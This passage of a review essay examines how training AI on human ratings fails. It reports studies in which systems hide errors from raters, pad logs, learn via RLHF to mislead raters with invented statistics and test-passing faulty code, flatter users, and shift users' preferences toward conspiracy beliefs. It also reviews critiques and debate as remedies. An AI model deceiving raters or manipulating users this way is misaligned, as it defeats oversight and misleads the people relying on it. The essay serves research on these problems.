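- An agent that hides errors looks worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 2.7$, but is really worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0$.

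Training on her ratings produces the agent that hides errors unless she thinks the chance of a concealed failure is above one in three.

Lang and colleagues describe two distortions. In deceptive inflation, the system gets better ratings by making raters overestimate its work even more. In overjustification, the system makes raters underestimate its work less, but in a way that leaves them with a worse result. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a rater who suspects that the agent skipped the job marks it down. The agent therefore learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

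"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that training on ratings from people who see only part of a system's behavior can fail in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the system earns higher ratings while raters overestimate its work more. In overjustification, the system does worse work while raters underestimate it less. At least one of these must occur whenever training produces a system worse than the best one, unless the best one would also have earned top ratings. Raters' average estimate of the work's value equals its true value, plus their average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. If a system looks better than the best one but is worse, either the overestimate has risen or the underestimate has fallen. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same log.

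Telling raters to be more suspicious is a poor substitute for showing them what happened. Suspicion reduces one distortion by removing the reward for hiding errors, but it worsens the other by increasing the reward for padding the log. Extra time doesn't help much either, since raters can't recover information from a blank log. Someone rating passport answers has a similar problem when a chatbot claims to have consulted the consulate's website and she can't see which page it read. Lang and colleagues' model doesn't strictly cover this case, because it excludes systems that tell raters directly how things went. Including them would probably make the problem worse.

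A designer who knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log could sometimes use their ratings to work out what they value. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary training had failed, and found the best behaviour in three of them. The method failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only an average value for the two possibilities, and the designer can't learn how much raters would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues attributed one of their three successes to luck, because the same ambiguity was present there.

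All of this assumes a single rater with fixed values who holds definite beliefs and calculates averages correctly. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't reason this way, and regard the assumption as optimistic. Their results show that raters who reason well can still reward concealment, but their model can't establish how often this happens in commercial training.

### Raters' beliefs about the system they are training

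A rater who sees everything can still misjudge what the system will be able to do once trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that steers perfectly, but a rater who rewards taking it may be training a car that steers imperfectly.

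In their model, the rater has a picture of the trained system, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. She values each action by its advantage, $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)$, which is how much better it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$ than to do what that imagined system would normally do there, assuming it carries on in its usual way afterwards. The probability that she prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\alpha S_1}}{e^{\alpha S_1}+e^{\alpha S_2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t),$$

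where the sum runs over the steps of clip $i$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably she picks the clip she values more. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with her expectations built into the scores.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best system that training can produce from the comparisons available. It needn't be a belief that the system will be perfect. If a rater's valuation of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by $\delta$, then the total reward $J$ of the trained system satisfies

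$$J \geq J^{*} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J^{*}$ is the total reward under the ideal belief. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 can cost at most 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it can cost up to 200, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. It also depends on strong assumptions: clips one step long, raters who never slip, and a system that stores a separate decision for every situation and obeys every rating. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by substituting the largest. Their argument for that step is brief, and two errors in one decision, overrating the risky action and underrating the safe one, would seem to add up.

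To test the idea beyond these assumptions, they simulated an agent crossing a 49-square grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random a fixed fraction of the time, and the simulated rater's assumption about that fraction could be right or wrong. At three of the four levels of randomness, the agent did best when the rater's assumption was correct. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better if the rater assumed it never moved at random.

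Dandekar and colleagues also ran an online study with people. They recruited 259 participants, excluded many who failed attention checks, and ended with three groups of 46. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed legal driving, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so it may not describe how people rate when they are unsure. The study is evidence that beliefs affect ratings, but it doesn't show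 whose ratings would have made a better car, because no car was trained on them.

For the passport question, a blunt "no, renew it first" is an excellent answer from a chatbot that always gets the rule right. If the chatbot will be wrong one time in five, raters should probably reward hedging. A rater who knows everything about passports could still misjudge the answer without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour as training goes on. Since one short video shifted people's choices, the designer would have to pick representative examples.

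### An impulsive self and a deliberate one

A person can also act against her own considered preferences even when she has all the information she needs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her, and the host refills the bowl, although she may have been hoping he would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, he would have been right to refill it. The paper is about media platforms, but developers face a similar problem when they train on ordinary users' clicks.

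In their model, a user moves through a stream of items. Each item is worth $v$ on average to her deliberate self, which could otherwise spend the time on something worth $W$. After each item, her deliberate self wants another with probability $q$. Once it no longer wants another, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also appeals to her impulsive self with probability $p$. If it does, she goes on to the next item without deciding; otherwise, her deliberate self chooses whether to leave.

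It follows that she consumes on average $1/(1-q)$ items that her deliberate self wants, and then $p/(1-p)$ more that it doesn't. Her average session length $L$ and her net benefit $U$ are

$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Let $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$. She consumes five wanted items and one unwanted one, and comes out 1.5 ahead. The platform can then change its content in several ways:

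- If the items become more gripping and $p$ rises to 2/3, her sessions lengthen to seven items and her benefit falls to 0.5.
- If the items become more worthwhile and $q$ rises to 5/6, her sessions also lengthen to seven items, but her benefit rises to 2.
- If the items become more gripping still and $p$ reaches 0.75, a visit would cost her 0.5 overall, so she stops coming.

An analyst who has only session lengths can't distinguish the first change from the second. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so the failure comes from inferring preferences from behaviour. Under the third change, a measure that had been rising steadily drops to zero without warning.

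In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the platform, so a user's visits reveal something about its preferences. Someone who keeps coming back expects to gain overall, although her visits don't show how much. This inference assumes that the deliberate self correctly predicts the impulsive one. If she underestimates how long she will stay, she may keep visiting even though it leaves her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data, combined with a model of the user's inner conflict, can help a platform find out which kind of content it is serving. A chatbot could collect such data by asking users later whether they were glad of an answer.

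Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, rather than derive, that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. This is reasonable for potato chips, but the problem Goodin raises about favouring a weak wish over a strong desire applies here too.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

The preferences of Kleinberg's two selves stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once the system has made him a believer. If developers train the system to maximize the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, over more than two steps, it learns to make him a believer because the later ratings outweigh the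 first.

Training on Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, even if he might otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of an aligned system and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations the system may only do nothing. They also note that someone can retell Bob's story, with the same numbers, so that the influence seems welcome, which means the mathematics can't determine which of a person's preferences should count.

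Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose some conditions that would narrow the choice. One of them, reflective endorsement, judges a whole course of events $\tau$ by the preferences $\theta_T$ that the person has at the end of it:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she would be in retrospect, and is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designer accepts. A traveller who grumbled at being sent to the consulate but was glad of it at check-in would count as endorsing the advice.

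Despite its name, the condition requires only that the person judge later. She may not have learned or thought about anything in the meantime, and a traveller who still believes a false answer can look back on it with satisfaction. A more serious problem is that the system may have changed the person who later judges it. Bob doesn't object to how he became a believer, so a system that converted him meets the condition.

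Kanwal and Tran add other conditions that would probably catch this case. One limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Another forbids the system from increasing that person's factual errors. But they leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence is too much and what the baseline should be, though they suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. They also admit that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

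A designer who asks long-standing users for their revised preferences faces the same difficulty, since years of using the chatbot may have led them to like what it does. She could compare them with people who have hardly used it. But if the two groups disagreed, the ratings alone wouldn't show whether the regular users had learned something from experience or had simply grown used to the chatbot.

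## Observational evidence: how ratings change on repetition, after a delay and after use

Kleinberg's and Carroll's models allow a person's preferences to conflict or change, but they assume that she has a preference when she gives a rating. Researchers can test that assumption by asking people to rate the same answer twice. If they ask again after people have used the answer, they can also see whether the ratings rise or fall.

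### Rating the same thing twice

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on surveys that asked people the same political questions months apart. On several issues, people's second answers were almost unrelated to their first. Many apparently had no opinion on those issues and answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who draw on this research, place the ratings used in AI training on a spectrum according to how much information they carry about what the rater values. At the bottom are non-attitudes, which carry none, because the rater has no view and gives a number only because the form requires one. A constructed preference is a judgment she forms on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. It carries some information, but might be different tomorrow. A genuine preference stays stable over time and when the question is reworded, and it predicts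 what she does. They put measurement artifacts, such as a score given to an unread answer, in a separate category.

One proposal is to check each rater's judgments against one another. A developer can show her the same item weeks later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or ask several questions about the same value. A rater who passes all these tests can still mislead the developer. If she takes "helpful" to mean comforting, she will always pick answer A, the flat yes to the passport question.

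Most preference datasets never show a rater the same answer twice, so nobody can use them to measure how often raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that allow some comparison. In one of them, PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. Among 683 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a much larger pool of pairs, reported in an appendix, the share was 55%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

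The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

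These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues left out the repeats on which people's ratings were consistent. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. They classed all 18 small-talk cases as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. Some raters may have had a reason to change their score, since a greeting that is fine at the start of a conversation can be irritating later.

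In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered the same in substance but worded differently.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
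| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

On the app requests, over a fifth of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, so the averages are almost the same. On the reactor requests, a similar share of raters changed their scores, but the average also fell by 15 points, so the wording introduced a shared bias that adding more raters wouldn't remove. One rater went from 100 to 0. The evidence is thin because it comes from three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

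Ghafouri and colleagues reported flipped majority labels on 18.6% of prompts and a 13.2-point shift in the average rating, also using PluriHarms data. Their appendix supports weaker claims. The 13.2 points is the difference in average rating between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

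To count flipped labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters on the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, so removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of the labels. Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed from panels drawn from everyone on 11 prompts, and the published 18.6% looks like the two counts added together. Panels of five also disagree by chance, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would flip if they kept a random half of the raters.

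"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning in these results. The raters did not score the same prompt twice. Instead, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across all prompts. But requests about privacy can differ a great deal in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices this will come out as less consistent and less strict than one who scores them all 95. This could partly explain why the more consistent raters gave much higher harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm score). Dropping the less consistent raters therefore changes whose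 judgments the labels reflect, but the study doesn't establish that the remaining raters judged better.

Removing raters who really do answer at random can strengthen a mistake. Suppose 20 of the 100 people who rated the passport answers had no view and picked at random, with about 10 choosing A. The other 80 then split about 63 to 17 in favour of A. If the developer drops the 20, A's share rises from 73% to 79%, and the gap between the fitted scores grows from 1.0 to 1.3. The remaining raters have clearer preferences, but they haven't read the entry rule.

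Developers could check for inconsistent ratings cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at 50 cents an item would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They found no personal characteristics that usefully predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

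### Asking again after something has happened

A rater who sees the same item twice usually hasn't learned anything in between. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to ask people for a second rating once they might have learned something. They built BITE, a Chrome extension that detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework. It then opens a small window where the user rates the answer on five-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

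BITE then waits for an email in the user's Gmail account that seems related. A language model first checks whether the email is about the same topic. The extension then compares the set of words in the email, $E$, with the set in the conversation, $C$:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap C|}{|E \cup C|}.$$

If $J$ is above 0.5, it shows her the original question and answer with a summary of her related activity, and asks whether she would now rate the answer differently. This threshold is strict. If the email and the conversation each contain 100 distinct words, they must share at least 67. An airline's message about a cancelled boarding pass might well not match a conversation about passport rules, because it uses other words. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say that a matching email doesn't prove the user acted on the answer.

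Eight people used BITE for two weeks. All were regular chatbot users, and most were students. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and for 71 of them it collected both an immediate and a follow-up rating, on average 44 hours apart. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. The ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
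| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People became less favourable on all five qualities, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about a fifth of the time.

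The clarity result suggests that very few people produced these changes. If 29 different people had each lowered their rating and nobody had raised theirs, the p-value would have been below one in 100,000. The p-value of .068 matches what the usual approximation for this test gives when four people change their ratings and all four lower them. The value for harmfulness fits three people who all raised their ratings by the same amount. So the tests probably compared people rather than conversations, and the 71 pairs carry much less information than 71 independent pairs would.

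The limits of the rating scale could also explain the direction of the changes. A score of 5 out of 5 for clarity can only go down, and the lowest score for harmfulness can only go up. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's scores change even when nothing has happened between ratings. On a five-point scale with most first ratings near the end, this alone could produce a pattern like the one in the table. The study had no comparison group that rated the answers again at a random time, without a related email, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

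The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues by email. A colleague told her the policy had been repealed, and she revised her rating after confirming this elsewhere. This closely resembles the passport case. Another participant followed a chatbot's recipe and needed YouTube to make sense of it, but she hadn't rated that conversation through BITE.

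Some revisions were upward. One participant read several papers for a school project and then decided that the chatbot's earlier answer was more relevant than he had first thought. Participants mostly attributed their changes to what they had found out or tried, not to the passage of time. This supports treating their follow-up ratings as informed preferences rather than just later ones, at least in the cases they described.

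Being asked for ratings may also have changed people's judgments. One participant said the repeated surveys made her notice how often chatbots were affirming, and decided not to take their praise too seriously. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that BITE may encourage people to be more critical. They also can't tell whether a revised rating reflects better judgment or hindsight bias, since they didn't measure how participants' decisions turned out. The study is good evidence that a tool can collect such ratings in everyday life, but it is too small to estimate how much immediate ratings overstate answer quality.

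### Ratings from Claude users

Developers of deployed chatbots have far more ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could disempower users. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines an interaction as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, leads her to value judgments that aren't really hers, or leads her to act against her own values.

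One conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could plausibly have these effects. Suppose a user suspects that her partner is manipulating her. If Claude confirms this without question, it could distort her beliefs. If it tells her to put self-protection first, it may replace her own values. If it writes a confrontational message and she sends it unchanged, she may be doing something she otherwise wouldn't.

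Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations of negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that isn't a demanding test on a four-level scale. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

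To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a different dataset of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across subject areas.

The researchers also looked for conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened, which they call actualized disempowerment. Examples include a user saying he had acted on a false belief, or that she regretted sending a message Claude wrote. The share of positive ratings was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

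Users who send a message usually find out how it went. In the summaries of these conversations, people said they were blocked, rejected or drawn into worse arguments, and some said the message hadn't sounded like them. A user who comes to believe that his colleagues are spying on him may never get a clear answer. Some users treated technical glitches and chance meetings as further proof, so almost anything that happened later could support the belief. They also acted on their beliefs by ending relationships or preparing public accusations, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

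This limits what a developer can learn by asking later. A delay corrects a rating only if the user discovers the error in the meantime, and some errors are more likely to be discovered than others. The user learns of the passport error at the check-in desk if the clerk checks the date. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that her former partner was a narcissist, she may never find out, and she might rate the answer just as highly a year later. To get an informed preference in such a case, the developer has to give the user the missing information.

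The thumbs data can't show whether a user changed their mind, because each conversation has only one rating. Users who regretted their actions may also have differed from the others in many ways before they acted. The comparison is partly circular too, because the researchers often identified actualized action distortion by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The researchers acknowledge that this explains the low ratings. They could count false beliefs without any sign of regret, so the two groups' ratings would probably have differed even if all the users had felt the same when they first read the answers.

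The higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential has a similar weakness. The classifier uses the user's messages as well as Claude's, and its criteria for distorted actions cover users who hand their decisions over to Claude. If someone accepts a script with "perfect", their conversation may be more likely to be flagged, and they may also be more likely to click thumbs-up. Users who leave feedback are also unusual, since people tend to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that the ratings should have been lower if users had found these features obvious and unpleasant, and this seems right.

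They also tested whether this approval carries over into training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N answers a reward model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that score well. With a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of disempowering answers barely changed as N grew.

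So the reward model neither favored nor discouraged disempowering answers, although users appeared to like them. The grader that identified these answers was noisy and the researchers made up the conversations, so the test is weak evidence of the size of any effect in ordinary use. It shows that a preference in users' thumbs ratings doesn't automatically carry over to the reward model, which may also depend on other data and instructions.

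### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which users' clicks did affect a released model. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the company's main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

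Giving more weight to the thumbs signal can make training favour flattery even if users' opinions haven't changed. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer ends up $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ points behind. At 40%, it ends up $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ points ahead. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

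OpenAI also tested the update before release, partly by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old version. The new version did well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the positive user ratings persuaded the company to go ahead. The user test was a poor check on the training because it relied on the same kind of judgment. If users like flattery at first sight, they will rate it highly both during training and in the test.

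OpenAI's account isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. To find out how much of the flattery came from users' clicks, the company would have to train versions with and without the thumbs signal, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

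OpenAI said it would respond by giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with answers that users come to regret, but it may not be enough. In the Claude data, users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied, so a developer that measured satisfaction after a month would still reward a chatbot for keeping them happy.

### Randomized experiments on flattery

Usage logs can't show whether flattery causes people to approve of an answer, because the users who get flattering answers may be the ones who ask for them. To avoid this problem, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to flattering or less flattering AI answers in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from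 their lives.

People who got the flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because people were randomly assigned to the answers, the flattery must have caused the difference in ratings. This supports the interpretation that immediate approval rewarded flattery in the Claude and GPT-4o cases, without relying on a company's account of its own product.

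The experiments are weaker evidence that participants were wrong to approve of the answers. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as the better outcome, which it probably usually is. But some participants may have been badly treated and right not to apologise. Participants reported what they were willing to do, and the researchers didn't observe how the conflicts ended. Participants also didn't rate the answers again after talking to the other person, so the experiments can't show what they would have preferred on reflection or in hindsight.

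Two other randomized trials followed people through longer use of AI systems. Sharma and colleagues report that neither found any clear lasting benefit to psychological health or well-being, though people in one trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. People's willingness to follow advice is therefore a poor sign that the advice helps them.

Cheng and colleagues could contact their participants a few weeks later and ask them to rate the answers again, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues did. Some would have heard the other person's side of the argument by then and might rate the flattering answers lower. But the flattering answers made participants less willing to approach that person, so the people the chatbot misled most may be the least likely to learn anything that would change their rating.

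## Experiments that give raters explanations and critiques

Misled users may never discover their mistakes and change their ratings, so a developer can instead help raters before they choose. Researchers have tried giving raters critiques of an answer, debates between AI systems, quotations from web pages and calculated consequences. Other researchers let raters choose unaided and then ask them to write down their reasons. Both kinds of text are called explanations, but they affect the training data differently.

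An explanation can change a rater's vote. Suppose the 100 people judging the passport answers first read a critique of answer A that quotes the entry rule, and only 10 still pick A. The gap between the fitted scores moves from about 1 in A's favour to about 2.2 in B's. The reward model still receives one winner per comparison, with no record that the raters read a critique.

Writing an explanation does not change a rater's vote. A still wins by 73 to 27, but the developer also sees that many of the 73 wrote something like "clear, no waffle" and others wrote "correct, any in-date passport is fine". A training method can use these comments to infer which features of an answer the raters rewarded. But the comment about in-date passports is false, and a method that relies on it will train the reward model on the error as well as the vote.

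### What unaided raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people with limited time judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read a long passage and decide which of two answers to a question was right. A model had picked one and written an argument for it. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and were not told which answers came from the model trained with RLHF.

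The researchers trained one version of the reading model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and another on the judgments of people who had no time limit. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
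|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before training, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. When the models had been trained on judgments made without a time limit, raters were wrong about their answers more often than chance.

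Raters kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented statistics that raters found convincing, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the few tests raters tried.

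Giving people more time to produce the training judgments didn't prevent the problem, since approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with either reward used on the reading task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was at fault. The models were small by current standards and the researchers tested only two tasks, so the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown. But raters on the reading task did have an explanation, the model's own argument, and that argument misled them.

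### Critiques, evidence and debates

One proposed remedy is a second AI model that points out faults in the first model's work. Saunders and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 and, according to Wen and colleagues, tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which most later work didn't do. In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe its results as mixed. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critic models that report more faults also tend to invent more of them.

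Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested which parts of an AI's assessment help people judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, are accurate. Overall, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, so the researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time. Separate groups of about 72 raters worked unaided or with different parts of the AI's output: its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and stated confidence.

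Only search results with quoted evidence clearly helped raters, raising their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though the screen warned that the assessment might be misleading. A one-turn debate, in which raters saw one assessment arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't, neither helped nor harmed them.

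Once the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%, and the quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest version of the assistance, with verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then uses it for a year may be relying on a result that no longer holds.

People also differ in how far they defer to an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed correct labels more often, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's errors. Over half the annotators didn't answer the attitude questions, so this is a weak basis for recruiting sceptical raters.

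More research time doesn't necessarily help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

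The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Either group could have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when they were wrong.

In an earlier study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning a chatbot. These participants did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall. Arguments for both sides may therefore protect raters when they most need it, although this comparison wasn't part of the planned analysis.

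Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report the most encouraging result for debate. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words.

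Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another group questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned to it. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group, 53 of whom were right at the end. Guessing would give about 46 right answers on average, and would fairly often give a number as far from 46 as 53 is. The group also started well below 50%, so people who dropped their first answer and picked at random would have improved too. The debate evidently made people less sure of mistaken beliefs, but the evidence that it led individuals to the truth is weaker. Pooling several people's votes after the debate was more accurate, at 62.5%, and letting groups discuss the question as well brought no further improvement.

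Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This matters to developers who use AI systems for part of the judging.

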